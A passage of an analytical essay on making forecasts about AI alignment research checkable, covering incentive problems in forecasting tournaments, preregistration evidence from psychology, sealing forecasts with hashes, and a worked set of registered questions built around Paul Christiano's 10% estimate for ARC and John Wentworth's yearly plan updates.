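Adding questions weakens the incentive to distort forecasts, since a bad miss on one question has less effect on the total score. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and competes with 30 others on five numerical questions, with prizes for the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one, and 17.3% after distorting two. After about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less. But in another simulation, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, skilled forecasters who exaggerated their confidence on five questions reached the top five about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the perfect forecaster. Real competitors also adjust their forecasts to win prizes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes one who searched for the submission with the highest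 chance of winning a prize.

A tournament on alignment theory would be especially vulnerable because it would have few questions. One remedy is a lottery in which better scores raise the chance of winning. In the example, the organiser could give each entrant a one-in-twenty chance, plus a twentieth of the amount by which their Brier score beats the average of the others'. Reporting an honest 10% instead of 0% would then improve the expected score by 0.01, which adds only $5 to the entrant's expected winnings from the $10,000 prize. Sempere and Lawsen warn that entrants have little reason to work if the odds depend only weakly on scores, but that making the odds depend more strongly on scores brings back the original problem.

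Some platforms have also used a score that rewards exaggeration without any prize. It averages a forecaster's Brier score over the time the question was open, and a question that resolves early counts as much as one that runs to its deadline. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question resolves no after a year. An early yes makes those two weeks the whole of the score, but after a no they are only $2/52$ of it. Someone who believes 10% does best to report

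$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 2/52}=74\%$$

for the first two weeks. Questions about open problems have the same shape, since a proof closes them early and the lack of one leaves them open until the deadline. The solution is to weight each day by the planned length of the question, as Metaculus does.

Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Organisers of a $50,000 AI tournament on Metaculus eventually required each participant to publish at least three comments. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". The loss could be much worse in alignment theory than in a tournament on elections, where other forecasters miss some useful analysis. An entrant who finds a counterexample to a popular ELK method has an advantage for as long as nobody else knows about it, although publishing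 it would be progress on the problem. Paying teams by their joint score removes the reason for secrecy within a team, but teams would still hide results from each other.

### One question in ninety-two

Tournament organisers have asked very little about theory:

| Project | Questions | On theoretical alignment problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 6 | 0 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, resolved questions | 38 | 0 |
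| Collaboration between sceptics and concerned, 2023 | 37 | 1 |
| Sage survey on AI in 2025 | 11 | 0 |

The Hypermind figure counts each benchmark once and includes two questions on computing power. The Sage questions, which the blog Planned Obsolescence lists, were about benchmarks, dangerous capabilities, revenue and public attention. The total of one in 92 is only a sample. It leaves out the 134 still-open questions from the 2022 tournament, the Metaculus tournament, the current panel, and standalone questions and markets, such as those on the ELK prize.

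A shortage of specialists explains less of this than one might expect. Few people can judge an ELK proposal, but forecasters don't have to be specialists. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. AI can also supply forecasts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the two on a benchmark of forecasting questions, though it extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Specialists are still needed to write the questions and judge the answers.

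Long horizons are a more serious obstacle. After three years, only 22% of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved, and people lose interest in a distant score. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the platform Foretell, who was discussing a question that could soon earn many points if it resolved yes, but could resolve no only in about five years. The forecaster said, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Organisers still ask about 2030 and even 2100, so long horizons can't be the whole explanation.

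A funder who wanted twenty good questions on theory could afford them. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $150,000 for the 2023 collaboration, or about $4,000 for each of the 37 questions, including all the discussion and forecasting. ARC spent nearly twice the amount of that grant on prizes for ELK proposals.

The bigger problem is probably that organisers choose questions an outsider can settle and many readers care about, such as those on benchmark scores. A theoretical solution to alignment meets neither condition if half the participants say it would not change their minds.

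An organiser could now run a separate tournament on formal problems. Each quarter, alignment researchers would submit fifty small mathematical statements they want settled. Forecasters would give each a probability, and the organiser would then let a fixed AI model spend up to $300 trying to prove or disprove it in Lean. This would produce 200 results a year for at most $60,000 in computing. If the results were independent, it would take less than two years to reach the 336 questions needed to tell a correct 70% forecast from a mistaken 60% one. Results from a single model would not be independent, so the organiser should use several models. The researchers should also choose statements of mixed difficulty, or the no-change rule will again score best. The tournament would measure how well each forecaster predicts which statements AI will settle, which is useful to someone deciding where to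 spend computing time. It would not cover problems like ELK that still lack a formal statement.

The 2023 question about a theoretical solution could be improved with little extra work. The sceptics and the concerned group could each choose one judge, and those two could choose a third. Before anyone made a forecast, each side would write down one result it would accept as a solution and one it would reject. If the sceptics could not describe any theoretical result that would change their estimate of the risk, the organiser would know to ask them about something else.

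## Registering a forecast in advance, worked on Paul Christiano's 2026 estimate

Researchers can make a checkable forecast about their own work without a tournament by registering it. This means storing the forecast with a reliable date, before anyone knows the result, in a place where nobody can alter it unnoticed. Registration stops people from rewording a forecast once they know the outcome and from reporting only the forecasts that came true.

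Paul Christiano's estimate of ARC's chances is a good one to practise on. In the summer of 2026 he returned to run ARC and gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The estimate includes a clear number but lacks most of the other parts of a checkable forecast.

### What registration did for psychology

Psychologists became much more interested in registration after Daryl Bem published studies that seemed to show people can sense the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics attributed his results to questionable practices, such as choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data, and pointed out that much ordinary psychology used similar methods. A hypothesis chosen this way will always look like a successful prediction.

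Leaving out failures also makes the record look better than it is. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that researchers published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative results. At those rates, if half of all trials had positive results, 67% of the published trials would be positive.

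Registered reports address both problems. Before anyone knows the results, researchers send a journal their hypothesis and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

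Selective publication alone probably can't explain this gap. If 44% of all studies had positive results and all of those appeared in print, journals would have had to reject 97% of the negative studies for the positive share to reach 96%. At the antidepressant rates, the share would have risen only to 62%. Rewording may explain some of the remaining gap. The studies may also have differed, because researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

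Registering a study without the journal's promise to publish it seems to reduce the share of positive results by less. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, in which 64% and 48% of registered studies had positive results, against 79% and 66% of unregistered ones. These gaps are about a third as large as the one Scheel and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, since the share of positive results among unregistered papers also differed across the three studies. But a smaller effect makes sense, because a researcher who registers a study and finds nothing can still choose not to publish it.

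In theoretical work, a funder could make a similar promise by agreeing to publish an account of the attempt however it ends. An experimenter can register a study before the data exist, but a theorist may already have most of a proof when registering, so theorists should also register what they have tried and proved so far.

### Other people's predictions, and sealed ones

Researchers can also collect forecasts from their colleagues. The Social Science Prediction Platform, led by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, gathers predictions of a study's results before the results are public. If most forecasters get a result wrong, nobody can dismiss it as obvious. A study that finds no effect also becomes more interesting if experts had predicted a large one.

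Alignment theorists could do the same in the weeks between finding a proof and announcing it, when the question is certain to resolve because they already have the answer. For example, between finding the counterexample to its conjecture about beating sampling by a definite margin and publishing on 4 December, ARC could have asked twenty outsiders whether the conjecture was true.

Some forecasts should stay secret for a while. In a comment on *The Plan 2022 Update*, John Wentworth wrote that he expected the next big advance in AI to be harder than the last. He wouldn't explain why, because listing the technical obstacles might help people overcome them. He could have written down his reasons, sealed them, and revealed them later.

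To seal a forecast, the author runs the text through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters, and publishes the string. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts with the same string. When the author publishes the text, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. Astronomers once used anagrams for this, but an anagram can have several solutions. Johannes Kepler turned Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a message about two moons of Mars.

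If readers know that the sealed text is "The probability is" followed by a whole percentage, they can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The author can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters before hashing. A dishonest author could also seal both a yes and a no, and later open only the correct one. A registry could stop this by listing every forecast an author seals, with an opening date, and giving the worst possible score to any not opened by then. The author must keep the exact file, because one extra space changes the hash.

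The main drawback of sealing is that nobody can criticise the wording. In the same post as his 10%, Christiano gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A reader objected that these methods were already failing to align current models. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gave this much better definition only because a reader could see the forecast and object to it.

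### Registering the finding that would make you give up

A theorist can register the answer they expect, the date by which they expect it, and the finding that would make them give up. Theorists rarely register the last. Christiano came close when he told a reader that ARC was prepared to give up on a method that does not scale as well as training does. To make this checkable, ARC might say that it will drop a method if, by the end of 2028, explaining a network with a million weights takes more than ten times as much compute as training it.

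Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions suggests another forecast, since it predicts that networks of different designs will form the same concepts. He could register a list of twenty concepts and a method for detecting them, and say that he will abandon the theory if fewer than five turn up in most of ten networks. He might object that such a result would show only that the detection method was bad. That would be fair if he said so beforehand, but he would then have to say what result he would accept as evidence against the theory.

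### Five years of Wentworth's plan

Wentworth has kept a better public record than most alignment theorists. Every December from 2021 to 2025, he published his plan for alignment or an update to it. The original version of *The Plan* proposed clearing up basic confusions about agents, then building an AI that learns human values. It also gave several forecasts, some of which depend on the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.

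| Made in | Forecast | Due | What Wentworth said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% chance that the plan works in time | When AGI arrives | Slightly more optimistic in 2022, below 50% in 2024 |
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate | Mid-2022 | "Basically didn't happen" |
| 2021 | A workable paradigm for alignment research in about 5 years | About December 2026 | Taking shape in 2022, hope largely gone by 2024 |
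| 2021, but private until 2022 | The plan will take about 8 years | About 2029 | On schedule after one year |
| 2022 | 40% chance that the field converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks | December 2023 to December 2024 | Apparently never scored |

The forecast about algorithms worked best as a forecast because it had a date and Wentworth himself reported the miss. He added that he had spent much of the time on conferences and on training people. In 2024 he also acknowledged a larger setback, writing that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and methods, and he lowered his estimate of a good outcome accordingly.

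Most of the others are hard to score. "Working" has no definition, so the 50% could be revised but never tested. The 40% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.16 if it resolved no. But interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, had become a large part of alignment research by 2024, and a generous judge might have called that convergence. The paradigm forecast included a fallback, that Wentworth would at least have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone joined him. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he called his main line of work "wide open, very exploratory", which doesn't sound like a paradigm, though only he can say whether he has one.

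In 2022 Wentworth reported that progress matched the eight-year estimate, which readers were seeing for the first time. There is no reason to doubt him, but an author who keeps one estimate private and publishes another can later compare progress with whichever fits better. Sealing the eight-year estimate by publishing a hash of it in 2021 would have taken a minute, and readers could then have checked that it dated from that year.

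A conditional forecast also can't be scored if the forecaster doesn't say how to check the condition. In December 2024, Wentworth thought that the excitement about new reasoning models was probably overblown, and that if it was, an AI winter was likely within a year or so. No winter came, so either the forecast was wrong or the excitement was justified. Nobody can tell which, because he had not said how to judge whether the excitement was overblown.

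### Christiano's two bets and three goals

In *Returning to ARC*, published around the beginning of August 2026, Christiano describes ARC's plan to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and then train the network to avoid the bad behaviour. The plan depends on two bets.

One bet is a broad version of Gowers's principle, that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. Christiano says people have eventually explained essentially every such surprise. Neural networks are an exception so far. For example, we can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems by running it, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing its weights. Christiano thinks networks are an exception only because they are more complex, and that the bet is very likely right.

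The other bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians find and explain patterns by hand. Training finds much more complicated behaviours by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations too. Christiano puts the probability of this below 50%.

A footnote defines the "most ambitious goals":

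- ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and separate learning about the world from testing the machinery that uses this knowledge.
- The explanations give mechanistic estimates as good as ARC wants, even for questions that sampling can't answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

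Christiano adds that if ARC fails, there is "a significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, but he doesn't give a number. The deadline for success is also unclear, because it is the point when ARC's labour becomes obsolete, which may happen gradually. ARC was hiring someone to automate its research, and in a few years two people there may be directing thousands of AI agents. Someone would then have to decide whether ARC's labour was obsolete.

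He is clearer about the benefit. He thinks ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. Without the example, many readers would have thought he meant two percentage points. The example also lets readers check the 10% chance of success. If success would cut the risk by 40%, and ARC's work now accounts for half the chance of success, the reduction is $0.10\times0.4\times0.5=2\%$, which matches his example. The 40% and the half are invented, but anyone who thinks success would remove nearly all the risk has to choose a much smaller number for ARC's contribution to get the same 2%.

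In a copy of the post from 25 August, Christiano describes ARC's research as his main focus "for the next six months", words he later removed. The edit didn't affect the forecast, but he could have changed the 10% just as easily. About five weeks after the post, he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, so a registered forecast should specify what happens if he leaves ARC.

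### Six questions instead of one

Someone who broadly agrees with Christiano could register the forecast as follows. The probabilities are not his, but illustrations chosen to give about his 10%.

> The forecaster posts these questions on 1 January 2027, on a public page that keeps its edit history. Three named judges will settle them by majority within three months of each deadline, using only papers, code and network weights that were public at the deadline. No judge has worked for ARC or OpenAI, funded ARC, or sat on either board. A result is ARC's if someone who worked there in 2027 or later led the work, even if that person has left, ARC has closed, or AI systems did most of it. Results do not count if ARC's researchers were already redundant, as defined in the last question. An estimate is not mechanistic if it treats a network's behaviour on some inputs as typical of others. Borderline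 results count as no.
>
> - By 31 December 2027, will ARC publish a mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter AlgZoo network's accuracy that matches sampling with equal compute? 40%.
> - By 31 December 2031, will ARC publish a program that explains trained networks without human help? The judges will test it on 20 new networks with at least a million weights each, trained on tasks they have kept secret. The program may use as much compute as training did. Its estimates must match sampling with equal compute for at least 15 networks. 35%.
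> - Will the program also pass this test, by the same date, on 20 networks trained on real text or images? 21%.
> - Will it pass both tests and also estimate, to within a factor of two, the frequency of at least 15 of 20 behaviours that are too rare for sampling to detect? The judges will plant these behaviours, so they will know the frequencies. 10.5%.
> - By 31 December 2027, will ARC say publicly that it no longer expects to achieve these goals? ARC's statement settles this question without the judges. 36%.
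> - By 31 December 2031, will ARC's researchers be redundant? The answer is yes if ARC says that its human staff no longer improve its research, or if the judges conclude this from its published work. 60%.

AlgZoo is ARC's collection of very small trained networks. The network in the question has to find the second-largest number in a list of ten. Christiano told a reader that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Another reader then claimed to have computed this network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but supplied an AI-written summary and kept the code private. Under the rule about public evidence, the judges don't have to assess such claims.

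The rule about boards would exclude people close to the forecast. ARC lists Christiano as its executive director and one of its three board members. The questions stay open if he leaves or if ARC merges with another group, unlike the market on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The test on text and images covers only half of the second goal. Judges can check whether a method works on real data, but it is much harder to tell whether the method has separated knowledge of the world from the machinery that uses that knowledge. It would be better to leave the separation out of the test than to have the judges guess.

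Christiano suggested another possible question to a reader interested in chess programs. Suppose both players move at random from a given position. He thought it "probably very tractable" to mechanistically estimate White's chance of winning more accurately than sampling does. Testing this wouldn't require a trained network, so the question could be settled within months.

### Whether the numbers fit together

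The 10.5% comes from three steps. There is a 35% chance of a program that explains trained networks, then a 60% chance that it also works on real data, and then a 50% chance that it can estimate very rare behaviour:

$$0.35\times0.6\times0.5=0.105.$$

The questions use the running products, 35%, 21% and 10.5%, because each of these will resolve. If they used the 60% and 50% as conditional forecasts instead, there would be a 65% chance that neither would be scored.

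The 35% is probably too high for someone with Christiano's other beliefs. He gives less than an even chance that finding explanations is tractable at all. If that chance is 45%, a 35% chance of success means that ARC gets there in time in 78% of the cases where it is possible, which seems optimistic for a small organisation in a hurry. Another chain gives almost the same answer:

$$0.2\times0.8\times0.65=0.104.$$

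The later probabilities can be higher because success at the first step would show that much of the approach was right. People often forget this when they break a forecast into steps, so their overall probability is too low. The two chains give the final goal the same probability but differ on the program. If ARC produces the program, that result will favor the 35% forecast over the 20% forecast by 1.75 to one.

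The intermediate questions matter because readers will probably learn very little from the final one. If Christiano says 10%, a sceptic says 1%, and ARC fails, the failure favours the sceptic by only $0.99/0.90=1.1$ to one.

Christiano's 10% covers the period until ARC's labour becomes obsolete, but the questions close at the end of 2031. If there is a 40% chance that the researchers will still have useful work to do then, some of his 10% falls in later years, so the forecast through 2031 should be a little below 10%.

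### A year without bad news

Christiano's remark about finding out early means that his 10% should not stay at 10%. Suppose that if ARC is going to fail, there is a 40% chance that it will recognise and announce this within a year, and that a project that is going to succeed never looks like a failure. The 40% is also an illustration. The chance of an announcement is then $0.9\times0.4=36\%$, the figure in the question above. If the year passes without one, the chance of success rises to

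$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.60}=15.6\%.$$

Nothing good needs to have happened for the estimate to rise. Some of the ways to fail would have shown themselves by then, and they have not. The size of the rise depends on how likely an announcement was:

| Chance that ARC would announce a failure within a year | Chance of success after a year without an announcement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% |
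| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 36% |

A research group may recognise a failure without announcing it. If ARC announced only half of the failures it recognised, the 40% would fall to 20%, and a quiet year would raise the estimate only to 12%. ARC might also give up on an approach that would have worked. If it wrongly announced failure in a tenth of the cases where it would otherwise have succeeded, the 15.6% would fall to 14.3%.

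About four months had passed by early December 2026. If announcements were equally likely throughout the year, that would justify raising the estimate from 10% to 11.4%. The figure should be lower than that, because Christiano expected any such discovery to take at least six months. The counterexample of 4 December isn't the announcement, since ARC called it only a small negative update.

If Christiano still says 10% in August 2027 and no announcement has come, readers can ask him why. He may have had other bad news, or he may not have thought an early discovery of failure was very likely. Wentworth's first update did account for the absence of bad news. He was slightly more optimistic after a year without a bad surprise, but noted that there was still plenty of time for one.

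### Research that aims at the score

Critics of public targets worry that researchers will work on whatever the judges can measure. The 2023 version of *The Plan* retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made useless thumbtacks when planners judged it by the number of nails, and useless lumps of metal when they judged it by weight. A theorist with a registered forecast might likewise choose a problem with a provable answer over a more important one that is still vague.

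Some evidence from psychology counts against this. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. However, the people who wrote those reports had committed to a plan for a single study, whereas a theorist may have to change direction several times before reaching a result.

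Wentworth answers that a plan is a prediction, not a target. He works on problems that would obstruct many different plans, and in 2022 he changed his mind about what kind of AI to aim for without changing his daily work. A researcher can likewise treat a registered forecast as a prediction, provided that funders do too. If a funder pays for each forecast that resolves yes, the forecast becomes a target whatever its author intended.

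The worry is most serious for small milestones. ARC's staff could spend a year working out the 432-parameter network by hand and learn little that helps with larger ones. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell sought an early practical result by spending three or four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor. They later called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. They weren't trying to meet a registered forecast, but having one could have led them to take on the same project.

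The test on secret networks is much harder to pass without the progress it is meant to measure. An outsider could also write a few extra questions about the programme and seal them until the deadline, so that researchers can't aim at them. Another person would need to check the questions before they are sealed, while bad wording can still be fixed.

### When authors judge themselves

Researchers usually know their own work best, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Wentworth opened his 2022 update by saying the plan was going "pretty well", based on his gut feeling about the rate of progress. Three years later, a reader complained that Wentworth's progress did not match how close he had claimed to be, and doubted that his main theoretical result was much of an advance. Christiano's post is also a job advertisement, and hiring is easier for a project with a 10% chance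 of success than for one with a 1% chance.

Self-assessment is still useful. Wentworth reported that the algorithms had not appeared, that the image editor was a mistake, and that his main hope for the field had faded. Outsiders would have struggled to establish any of this, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. An author's report of failure is generally more believable than a report of success, because admitting failure goes against the author's interests.

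For this reason, in the questions above, ARC's own statement settles whether it has given up, but outside judges decide every claim of success. ARC could still avoid the subject, so Christiano should promise to publish a review by a fixed date, perhaps 31 December 2027, with a new probability for each of the three goals. If the review doesn't appear, readers will at least know that he missed a deadline that was entirely in his power to meet.
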